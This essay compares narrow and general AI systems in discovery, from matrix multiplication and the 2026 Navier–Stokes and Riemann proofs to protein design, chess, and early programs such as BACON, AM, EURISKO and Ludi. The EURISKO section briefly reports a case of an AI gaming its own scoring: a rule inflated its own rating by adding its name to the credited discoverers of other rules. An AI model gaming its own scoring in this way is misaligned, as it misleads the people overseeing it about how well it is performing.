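Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was for AlphaFold, and it went to the people who led the work, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. Krenn and colleagues, by contrast, write that Urania "discovered the solutions" and that they themselves investigated the physics afterwards.

Herbert Simon's view of scientific discovery as heuristic search supports crediting the programs. If he is right, a program that searches successfully has discovered something, whether or not it has a scientist's motives. The philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi argued in 2022 that the usual search for a single discoverer fails even for human science, where many people contribute different parts. They would instead credit a collective, which can include an AI system along with the people and other things that contributed.

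Those who see the programs' work as computation within a human discovery can appeal to the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that discovering something involves recognising both that it exists and what it is. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 but thought it was ordinary air without phlogiston, so Kuhn was reluctant to call him its sole discoverer. The halicin network did less than Priestley by this standard. It gave a molecule a high score, and biologists established that the molecule killed bacteria, how it did so and why that mattered. Chollet's distinction between an intelligent process and its product also supports this view, because people designed the network and collected its training data.

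Kuhn's standard makes it hard to credit a program with a complete discovery, but the program's contribution is still not trivial. Nobody could have tested 107 million molecules by hand, and the researchers had not thought of halicin as an antibiotic before the network ranked it highly. A collective account can describe this division of work more precisely than crediting the discovery to either the machine or the people alone. It can also show who or what was responsible for an error. A-Lab's robots made compounds, but the automated analysis misidentified some of them, and the researchers did not catch the mistakes before announcing the results as new materials.

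## What happened when general models worked on the same problems?

Between 2022 and 2026, specialised programs and general-purpose models both worked on matrix multiplication, mathematical proof, protein design and chess. General models went much further in matrix multiplication and mathematical proof. Specialised programs are still far ahead in chess, and laboratory evidence so far suggests they are ahead in protein design too.

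### Multiplying small matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The standard method for 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, but more additions. Because the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, his method also works on larger ones. Applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

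In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for better methods into a game for AlphaTensor, a narrow system derived from AlphaZero. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers, T, which records the products that make up each entry of the answer. On each turn the player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w, multiplies them together to form another array, and subtracts that from the board. The player wins by reducing the board to zeros, which means that

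$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

Each turn corresponds to one multiplication, so a win in R turns gives a method that uses R multiplications. In arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, each list for a 4-by-4 problem has 16 entries. That allows about 2^48, or 280 trillion, moves per turn, compared with 4,672 for AlphaZero's chess network. The researchers also trained the network on boards they had made by adding up random moves, so they already knew a solution to each one.

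AlphaTensor found a 47-step method for 4-by-4 matrices modulo 2, but the method doesn't work for ordinary numbers. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a 48-step method that does, though it uses complex numbers. Its language model rewrote a standard program that searches for methods numerically, instead of playing AlphaTensor's game, and AlphaEvolve kept the versions that found shorter methods. The general model therefore improved a narrow search, which then found the method. The mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon produced a 48-step version without complex numbers.

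### Why better small cases did not lead to 9/4

Computer scientists care most about how the work grows as matrices get very large. If a method multiplies k-by-k matrices in m steps, repeating it on n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, where

$$\omega = \frac{\log m}{\log k}$$

For 4-by-4 matrices, a method with 49 steps gives an exponent of about 2.81, one with 48 gives 2.79, and one with 47 gives 2.78. By 2024 mathematicians had already lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by other routes, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. A 4-by-4 method would need fewer than 23 steps to match that, since 4^2.25 is about 22.6, but Markus Bläser had proved in 1999 that it needs at least 28. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve therefore could not have reached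 the true exponent by finding better methods for 4-by-4 matrices.

The first half of OpenAI's result, from October, proves that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable for matrix multiplication. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited the proof to an unnamed internal model. The proof applies a theory of Strassen's to polynomial multiplication. The theory determines what is possible with very large arrays without writing out a method for each size. Human researchers then extended the result. Rafael Pass found a separate proof that constructs the method, and other mathematicians showed that it works in every number system. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the argument and gives an explicit algorithm.

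The second half proves that no method can do better, which takes a different kind of idea. AlphaTensor searched for one good method, and anyone can check a method by multiplying it out. A lower bound is a claim about every possible method, so searching for methods can't prove it.

Maier describes the argument as a proof by contradiction that takes a long detour. If some method did beat 9/4, mathematicians could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, a task with no obvious connection to matrices. But a separate theorem limits how small such a network can get, and the repeated shrinking would eventually go below that limit, so no such method can exist.

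Most of the 111 pages construct the shrinking procedure from a geometric picture. The proof assigns each array a number that behaves like a distance between the locations of its indices. For matrix multiplication, the critical arrangement is a tripod with equal arms, and its proportions give the ratio 9/4. The proof combines algebra, sorting, circuit theory and geometry. AlphaTensor could not have stated this argument, because its only moves are lists of numbers to subtract.

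### From the Mathematical Olympiad to research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean provides a reliable way to check AlphaProof's results, roughly as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero. DeepMind used a version of its general model, Gemini, to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it also practised on variations before solving the original. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which suggests extra points and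 lines to draw, with a program that deduces what follows from the diagram. People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Lean-based systems had also improved. According to the timeline on Lean's website, Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold standard in 2025 and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver. At the Olympiad level, then, a system that worked in formal mathematics could do as well as the general models.

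General models moved on to research in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the change to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

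$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscosity term, νΔu, smooths the motion out. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether viscosity always keeps a smooth three-dimensional flow smooth, or whether the flow can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

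On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says that an internal system produced the proof, which comes with a Lean version. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents did the work under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model that isn't public. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

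Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, were already working on a rival proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that they were building on a programme started by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Live Science reported that month that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen it. In November the pair announced a stronger result, also with heavy use of AI, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force. Because of the dispute, it is uncertain how much people contributed to the first proof. They at least chose the problem and directed the agents, and if Buckmaster is right, part of the approach also came from people.

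### The Riemann proof

The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, li(x), by very little:

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \qquad \text{for } x \ge 2657$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

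On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean long, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. These communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, compared the theorem with the library's own statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

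The division of labour is clearer here than for Navier–Stokes because Alpöge described it in a letter, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques, one of them very new, that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. From then on, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

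He gives one of Claude's suggestions as an example. An older method, due to Sergei Stepanov, proves a version of the hypothesis for curves in finite number systems. It counts the points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero M times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if there are N points then

$$N \cdot M \le d, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{M}$$

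Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, because finding repeated zeros involves differentiating, and nobody can differentiate a whole number in the ordinary sense. Claude proposed imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

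The finished argument uses ideas from across number theory. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the proof himself. In March the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Williams, had said that proving the hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. This is similar to Fodor's point about science, but within a single subject, since a fact from any part of mathematics might matter.

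### Designing proteins that bind

A binder is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, for example to stop a virus or a hormone from attaching to a cell. RFdiffusion, a specialised model that David Baker's group published in 2023, starts from a random cloud of amino acid positions and gradually turns it into a plausible protein shape that fits the target. A second specialised model then generates a sequence of amino acids likely to fold into that shape, and researchers use a structure predictor such as AlphaFold to filter out designs that look wrong.

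In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether a general model could take over the first of these jobs. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that, for one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran a program to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. Specialised models still supplied the sequences and picked which designs to test.

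A partner company, Onava, made 322 of GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments. Results also varied a great deal between targets. According to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, 18 of the 35 successes were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. The RFdiffusion paper covered three of GPT-6.2's five targets, including TrkA but not IL-17A, and those three produced nine of the 35 successes. The overlap therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-6.2 had the harder set.

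OpenAI's models did better in a second experiment, where the task was to design new sequences rather than new shapes. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. This task is easier because the starting molecule already binds.

They also scored well on several computer tests against specialised models:

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
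|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Work out how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

An unreleased research model scored the 43.7%, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. oaoage also notes that the models may have memorized some of the test answers from their training data, and that they do poorly at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, the problem that AlphaFold solved. The test only scores designs by computer, much like the energy calculation that led to GNoME's errors, so the laboratory results deserve more weight.

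A general model achieved a higher success rate, but it relied on specialised models throughout. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude run a full design project for 15 targets. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) reports that it produced working binders for 14 of them. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) quotes figures showing that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, or about 27%. Claude ran RFdiffusion's successor and many other protein models, with instructions of about 30,000 tokens on how to use them. Horsman argues that the advance was that someone without expertise in protein design could now direct these tools in plain language, not that Claude had learned protein physics.

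### Playing chess against Stockfish

General models are much weaker at chess than the engines. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that moves at random, then rated some of the best by having them play an engine set to different strengths. *Deep Research Report* (2026), a compilation of published ratings, gives one of them, OpenAI's o3 at its lowest reasoning setting, 758 points on that test. It lists Stockfish 17.1 at 3,653. The usual formula for the weaker player's expected score, where D is the difference in rating, is

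$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

With a gap of 2,895 points, the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in 17 million games. The real figure could be quite different, because the two ratings come from separate groups of opponents, but nobody would expect o3 to win. Newer models are probably stronger, though even the best still lost some games through illegal moves in the summer of 2026.

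GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct has the highest rating of any general model in the compilation, about 1,800, even though it is an old model and far worse than o3 at mathematics. Evidently, chess strength doesn't automatically rise with general ability. The type of network doesn't explain the general models' weaker play, because the grandmaster-strength network that learned from Stockfish was also a transformer, like most language models, but it was trained only on chess.

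People can easily misread a system's breadth, as with Princeton's Queen model, which chooses a chess move, explains it in words, and has a rating of 2,697. Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, which processes the position and passes its output to a small language model. Without that network, the rest of Queen scored 514 and lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

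A general model could also write a chess engine instead of choosing the moves itself. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested this approach on the video game StarCraft by giving language models one hour each to write a program that plays the game. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs, though people had spent years developing those. Models that practised more against strong opponents during the hour tended to score higher, much as AlphaGo's successors improved by playing better versions of themselves.

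### Did these results need a general model?

The mathematical results show that general models can do original work of a very high standard, but not that only a general model could have done it, because these models also had other advantages.

The general models came later and used far more computing power. Nobody has let 10,000 copies of AlphaProof work on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 results is due to breadth. The narrow systems also had smaller goals. DeepMind built AlphaTensor to find methods for multiplying matrices of particular sizes, so its failure to find the matrix multiplication exponent is little evidence of what a narrow system built to prove theorems about matrices could do.

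General models have also taken over much of the engines' way of learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning among the ingredients of that model. A common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes a group of answers to one problem, each with a reward r from an automatic scorer, and strengthens or weakens each answer in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

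where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the spread. If two answers out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The procedure doesn't need an example of a good answer from a person, and neither did AlphaGo Zero's. So the success of general models at mathematics partly supports those who were impressed by the engines, since practice against a reliable scorer may have mattered as much as broad knowledge did.

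AlphaProof, a narrow system, also relied on a general model. It could practise on so many problems only because a version of Gemini had translated them into Lean. None of the four comparisons comes close to a fair experiment, which would train two models of the same size with the same computing power, one on mathematics alone and one on everything, and give both the same unsolved problems.

It is also unclear how general some of the successful systems are. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are certainly general. OpenAI says Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and the same model can fill in tax forms. But the public can't use the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, so outsiders can't test what else it does or learn how much of its training went into mathematics.

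People may also be able to reach some of these results without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, more than 900 pages long and produced without AI, though he says it still has problems. A human proof would show that the problem doesn't require a system with as much knowledge as Claude, but it wouldn't show that a narrow machine could solve it, since Masullo has a general mind.

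The evidence is stronger for the practical claim that general models solve such problems sooner. Specialised provers had a head start of several years in formal mathematics, yet general models were the first to solve the famous problems. Breadth probably helped in at least one way, by letting Alpöge discuss half-formed ideas with Claude in ordinary language. A system that accepts only precise statements in Lean could not have done this.

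In protein design and chess, by contrast, the specialists did better, and computing power doesn't explain this. GPT-6.2 is newer than RFdiffusion and must have taken far more computing power to train. RFdiffusion learned from a large collection of measured protein structures, and Stockfish's network learned from an enormous number of chess positions. Where people can supply that much training data for a single task, a specialist can apparently beat a much larger model that divides its training among thousands of tasks.

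### Is formal mathematics a science or another game?

Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that a shallow system might prove theorems that humans can't. If formal mathematics is just another game, scored by a proof checker, the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence of what AI can do in chemistry. Williams raises this possibility, suggesting that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

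The checker certainly matters. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. A chemist's claims also lack such a check, since no program can certify them. Yudkowsky, reacting to the Riemann proof in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, expected the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include much of science, but a laboratory test can take months and can go wrong because of something as unexpected as a loose cable.

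In another respect, proving theorems is much less like chess, where the pieces are fixed. A mathematician can introduce any new definition, and difficult proofs often depend on finding the right one. The "price" in the 9/4 proof is an example. People formed new concepts from the material that Melvin and the knot network produced, but here the AI formed the concept itself and then used it. Battleday and Gershman count choosing the right concepts as part of the hard problem of science, so a system that can do this in mathematics has an ability that no Go engine has. However, the AI has shown this ability only on questions that people had already stated precisely.

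Mathematicians also hoped that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would bring ideas they could use elsewhere. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, and thousands of published results already assumed it. According to Maier, nobody can yet explain this proof from beginning to end, and Alpöge decided not to publish a prose version that ran to more than 250,000 pages. He expects other mathematicians to simplify it greatly. Lean can't measure how much a proof explains, so that work will have to rely on the judgement of people, or of AI systems that can tell a useful explanation from a merely correct one.

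## Can a narrow system choose its own problem?

In 2026 an AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, but people had been asking what that exponent is since Strassen's discovery in 1969. Choosing a question worth answering is a different task from answering it, and Battleday and Gershman argued in 2024 that humans were still the only intelligent systems that could do both.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

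Battleday and Gershman think the real barrier to automating science is the hard problem of coming up with a question. The easy problem is answering a question that is already well specified, though that may still take years of engineering. They describe great scientists as "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems". They think the hard problem also arises outside scientific revolutions, because new graduate students struggle to decide what to work on.

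James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism is one of their examples of how people choose a problem, because each change he made to his model also changed what he was trying to explain. Maxwell began with only Michael Faraday's observations of magnets and currents, and pictured magnetism as a medium full of spinning vortices. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels engineers put between gears. The particles turned out to be a good model of electric current, so he widened the theory to cover currents, and later static electricity and light.

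Programs that repeat historical discoveries usually start after a person has chosen the problem. AI Feynman, a program from 2020, finds formulas that fit tables of data. To recover Newton's law of gravity, it received a table with the force between two objects and nine other columns for their masses, their positions in three dimensions and the gravitational constant. Newton had to decide for himself that only these quantities mattered.

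STAHLp, a program from the 1980s, "discovered" oxygen from two statements. One came from the phlogiston theory and the other from Joseph Priestley's experiments on calx, the powder that mercury forms when heated:

$$\text{mercury} = \text{calx} + \text{phlogiston}, \qquad \text{calx} = \text{mercury} + \text{gas}$$

Together the two statements imply that calx consists of itself plus phlogiston and a gas, which is impossible. STAHLp searched for the correction that would disturb the fewest other beliefs, and added the gas to the mercury side of the first equation. But its programmers had picked the two statements from a mass of confusing evidence, including many experiments that had failed to show that metals other than lead gain weight when heated. The programmers also allowed a gas in the equations from the start, whereas Lavoisier had needed a new concept to do that.

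People also did the hard part of AlphaFold's work by narrowing the problem. The original protein-folding problem was to explain how a chain of N amino acids finds its shape among roughly 8^N possibilities, or about 10^90 for a chain of 100. AlphaFold's designers asked only for the final shape, so they could use evolutionary data, which reveal little about how the protein reaches it.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

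BACON, which Pat Langley began developing in the 1970s, was also given its variables, but it built new quantities out of them. Kepler's third law connects a planet's average distance from the Sun with the time it takes to orbit it. BACON needed only three rules to find this law. It reported a law when a quantity was constant, divided one quantity by another when the two rose together, and multiplied them when one rose while the other fell.

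| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

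Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a later version that also rediscovered Ohm's law and a form of the ideal gas law. It could learn to ignore irrelevant variables, so the programmer didn't have to supply only the right ones. But it formed new quantities only by combining the ones it received, and Langley had decided that it should look for constants.

People can do this part too. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon gave 14 people the planetary numbers without saying what they were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Yet 75 years passed between Copernicus's book and Kepler's discovery in 1618. In *Why Didn't Copernicus Figure Out Kepler's Third Law Decades Earlier?*, Strassler (2022) attributes some of the delay to arithmetic, since calculations that now take an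 instant could take all day. Kepler also had to think that the two columns were worth comparing. Since the 1590s he had been asking why the planets have the distances and speeds they do, a question few astronomers before him had asked.

A program can learn a lot about orbits without forming the concept that explains them. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but when the researchers tried to extract a law of gravity from it, they got a different wrong law for each system.

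### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM had no target law. It started with about 115 elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. As Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, some rules suggested topics, experiments and definitions, while others rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness". AM kept a list of possible tasks and worked on the highest-rated one.

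After AM had arrived at numbers and multiplication, it reversed multiplication to find the divisors of a number. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so it collected the numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also singled out numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, which has more than any smaller number. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these, but Lenat had not known about them.

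AM chose its own questions within a small part of mathematics, using Lenat's criteria for what was interesting. It then ran out of good ones. Lenat and Brown thought this happened because its rules suited sets and simple numbers, and it could not invent new rules for the subjects it reached later.

They also found that AM had benefited from its programming language, Lisp. AM made new concepts by altering short Lisp programs. For example, one program checks whether two lists are identical by comparing them item by item. If the item comparison is deleted, the program checks only whether the lists are the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes in Lisp often produced valuable mathematical concepts like this, so Lenat had unintentionally given AM a search space in which such concepts were close together.

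Haase notes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but a methodological failure because nobody followed up to study why it succeeded and failed.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, represented its rules the same way as its concepts, so it could also change the rules. He describes it in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*. EURISKO designed fleets for a space war game that gave each player a budget of a trillion credits. It chose many slow, heavily armoured ships, while most rivals built fewer and bigger ones, and it won the national tournament in 1981. It won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the game's rules.

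Lenat reviewed EURISKO's results after about every 12 hours of computing, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The war game also had a clear objective, so it was an easy problem in Battleday and Gershman's sense. EURISKO's ability to rewrite rules also caused a problem, because one new rule raised its own rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers of other valuable rules.

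### Programs that make conjectures

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote the program Graffiti in the 1980s to propose conjectures about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). The program has a collection of graphs and a list of numerical properties, such as the average distance between points. It proposes inequalities between these properties and discards any that fail for a graph in the collection. If a mathematician later finds a counterexample, it goes into the collection.

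Most of the inequalities that survive are dull, so Fajtlowicz added a test of interest. Suppose Graffiti already has several upper bounds f₁, f₂, … on some property. It keeps a new bound f only if

$$f(G) < \min_j f_j(G) \quad \text{for at least one graph } G \text{ in the collection}$$

The new conjecture must therefore add information about at least one known graph beyond what the earlier ones provide. This test doesn't measure beauty or usefulness, but it removes most of the repetition.

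One of Graffiti's conjectures is that, in any connected graph, the size of the largest set of points with no two directly joined is at least the average distance between points. In a row of four points, for example, the largest such set has two points and the average distance is about 1.67. The mathematician Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and Graffiti's other conjectures led to dozens of papers. A very narrow program had produced questions that professional mathematicians thought worth their time, although Fajtlowicz chose the properties and the mathematicians decided which conjectures to work on.

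The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni, Ido Kaminer and colleagues at the Technion in Israel described in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. One of its discoveries was

$$\frac{e}{e-2} = 4 - \cfrac{1}{5 - \cfrac{2}{6 - \cfrac{3}{7 - \cdots}}}$$

One of its methods calculates many fractions of this kind and many simple expressions containing the constant, then looks for pairs with the same value. It first compares a few digits, then checks any matches to many more digits. If it compared a million fractions with a million expressions, chance alone would produce about 100 pairs that agree to ten decimal places, but almost certainly none that agree to 50.

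Mathematicians soon proved some of these conjectures, and a few turned out to follow easily from known results. The program selects formulas only by numerical agreement, within a form that people chose. It has no way to test whether a formula would help answer another question, such as whether a constant can be written as a fraction of whole numbers.

### A board game designed by a program

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026) says that true invention by an AI would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. A narrow program had already invented a game that people buy and play.

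Cameron Browne, an Australian researcher, wrote the program Ludi for his doctorate. It started with the rules of 79 existing games, broken into parts such as the board, the legal moves and the winning condition. Ludi combined and altered these parts to make new games, played each one against itself, and measured 57 features, such as how often games were drawn and how often a player came from behind to win. Its overall score for a game g was a weighted sum of the measurements c:

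$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(g)$$

Browne estimated the weights w by asking people to compare existing games and working out which features correlated with the games they preferred.

Ludi produced 1,389 games, of which 19 were good enough to play. The best known is Yavalath, which went on sale in 2009. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of 61 hexagons. A player who gets four in a row wins, but a player who gets three in a row without getting four loses. A player can therefore trap an opponent by threatening to make four in a row when the only space that blocks it would give the opponent three in a row.

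A board game is a problem for its players, so in one sense Ludi did choose a new problem. But people supplied the game elements it combined, and it measured how interesting a game was by an average of human taste. Yavalath is also much simpler than Go.

A program could probably measure part of what Hassabis means by depth. One rough measure is the number of skill levels between a beginner and the best player, where players at each level beat those one level below 75% of the time. A program could estimate this for any new game by playing against itself. In 2020, DeepMind and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik similarly used AlphaZero to study how nine altered versions of chess would play, though people chose the alterations. It is harder to measure elegance or to predict whether people would still study the game after 3,000 years. Even a clear pass would not show that the inventor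 was a general-purpose system, since a much better version of Ludi might also pass.

### Deriving relativity from old texts

Hassabis's second test, which is about science, proposes training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he told an audience in February 2026 that if it could, "that would be AGI". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he says he wants AI to invent its own hypotheses as well as prove existing ones.

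This test is a good way to find out whether a system can form a radically new theory, because the result is easy to check. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about 0.85 arcseconds. General relativity gives twice that,

$$\alpha = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75 \text{ arcseconds}$$

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A system that had really found the theory would get the larger number. It would also explain why Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which astronomers already knew.

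It is a weaker test of choosing a problem, because Einstein had already picked this one by 1907. That year he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and he published the idea well before 1911. A system that reads his papers would therefore start with the question and one of the main clues. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for other discoveries, in which experts act as research assistants and supply the results of any experiment that was possible at the time. The system would then at least have to choose its experiments.

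Failing would show very little, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed. If the system passed, that would show it could do this kind of science, but a narrower system might be able to do it too.

Several groups have trained language models only on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on texts from before 1900 and gave it later evidence, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. 科技日报 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to the photon. The model usually failed, and mostly imitated the style of old texts. Someone who already knew the right answer also had to recognize the good suggestion.

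Hla's *GPT-1905* has a later cutoff, so its training text covers Planck's early work but not special relativity. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of older text. They also compared such models on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest texts | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
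|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does little better than guessing on school science is unlikely to discover general relativity. Part of the problem is the quality of the training text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary computer scans of old pages as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scans raised this to 70%. They estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the models of 2026.

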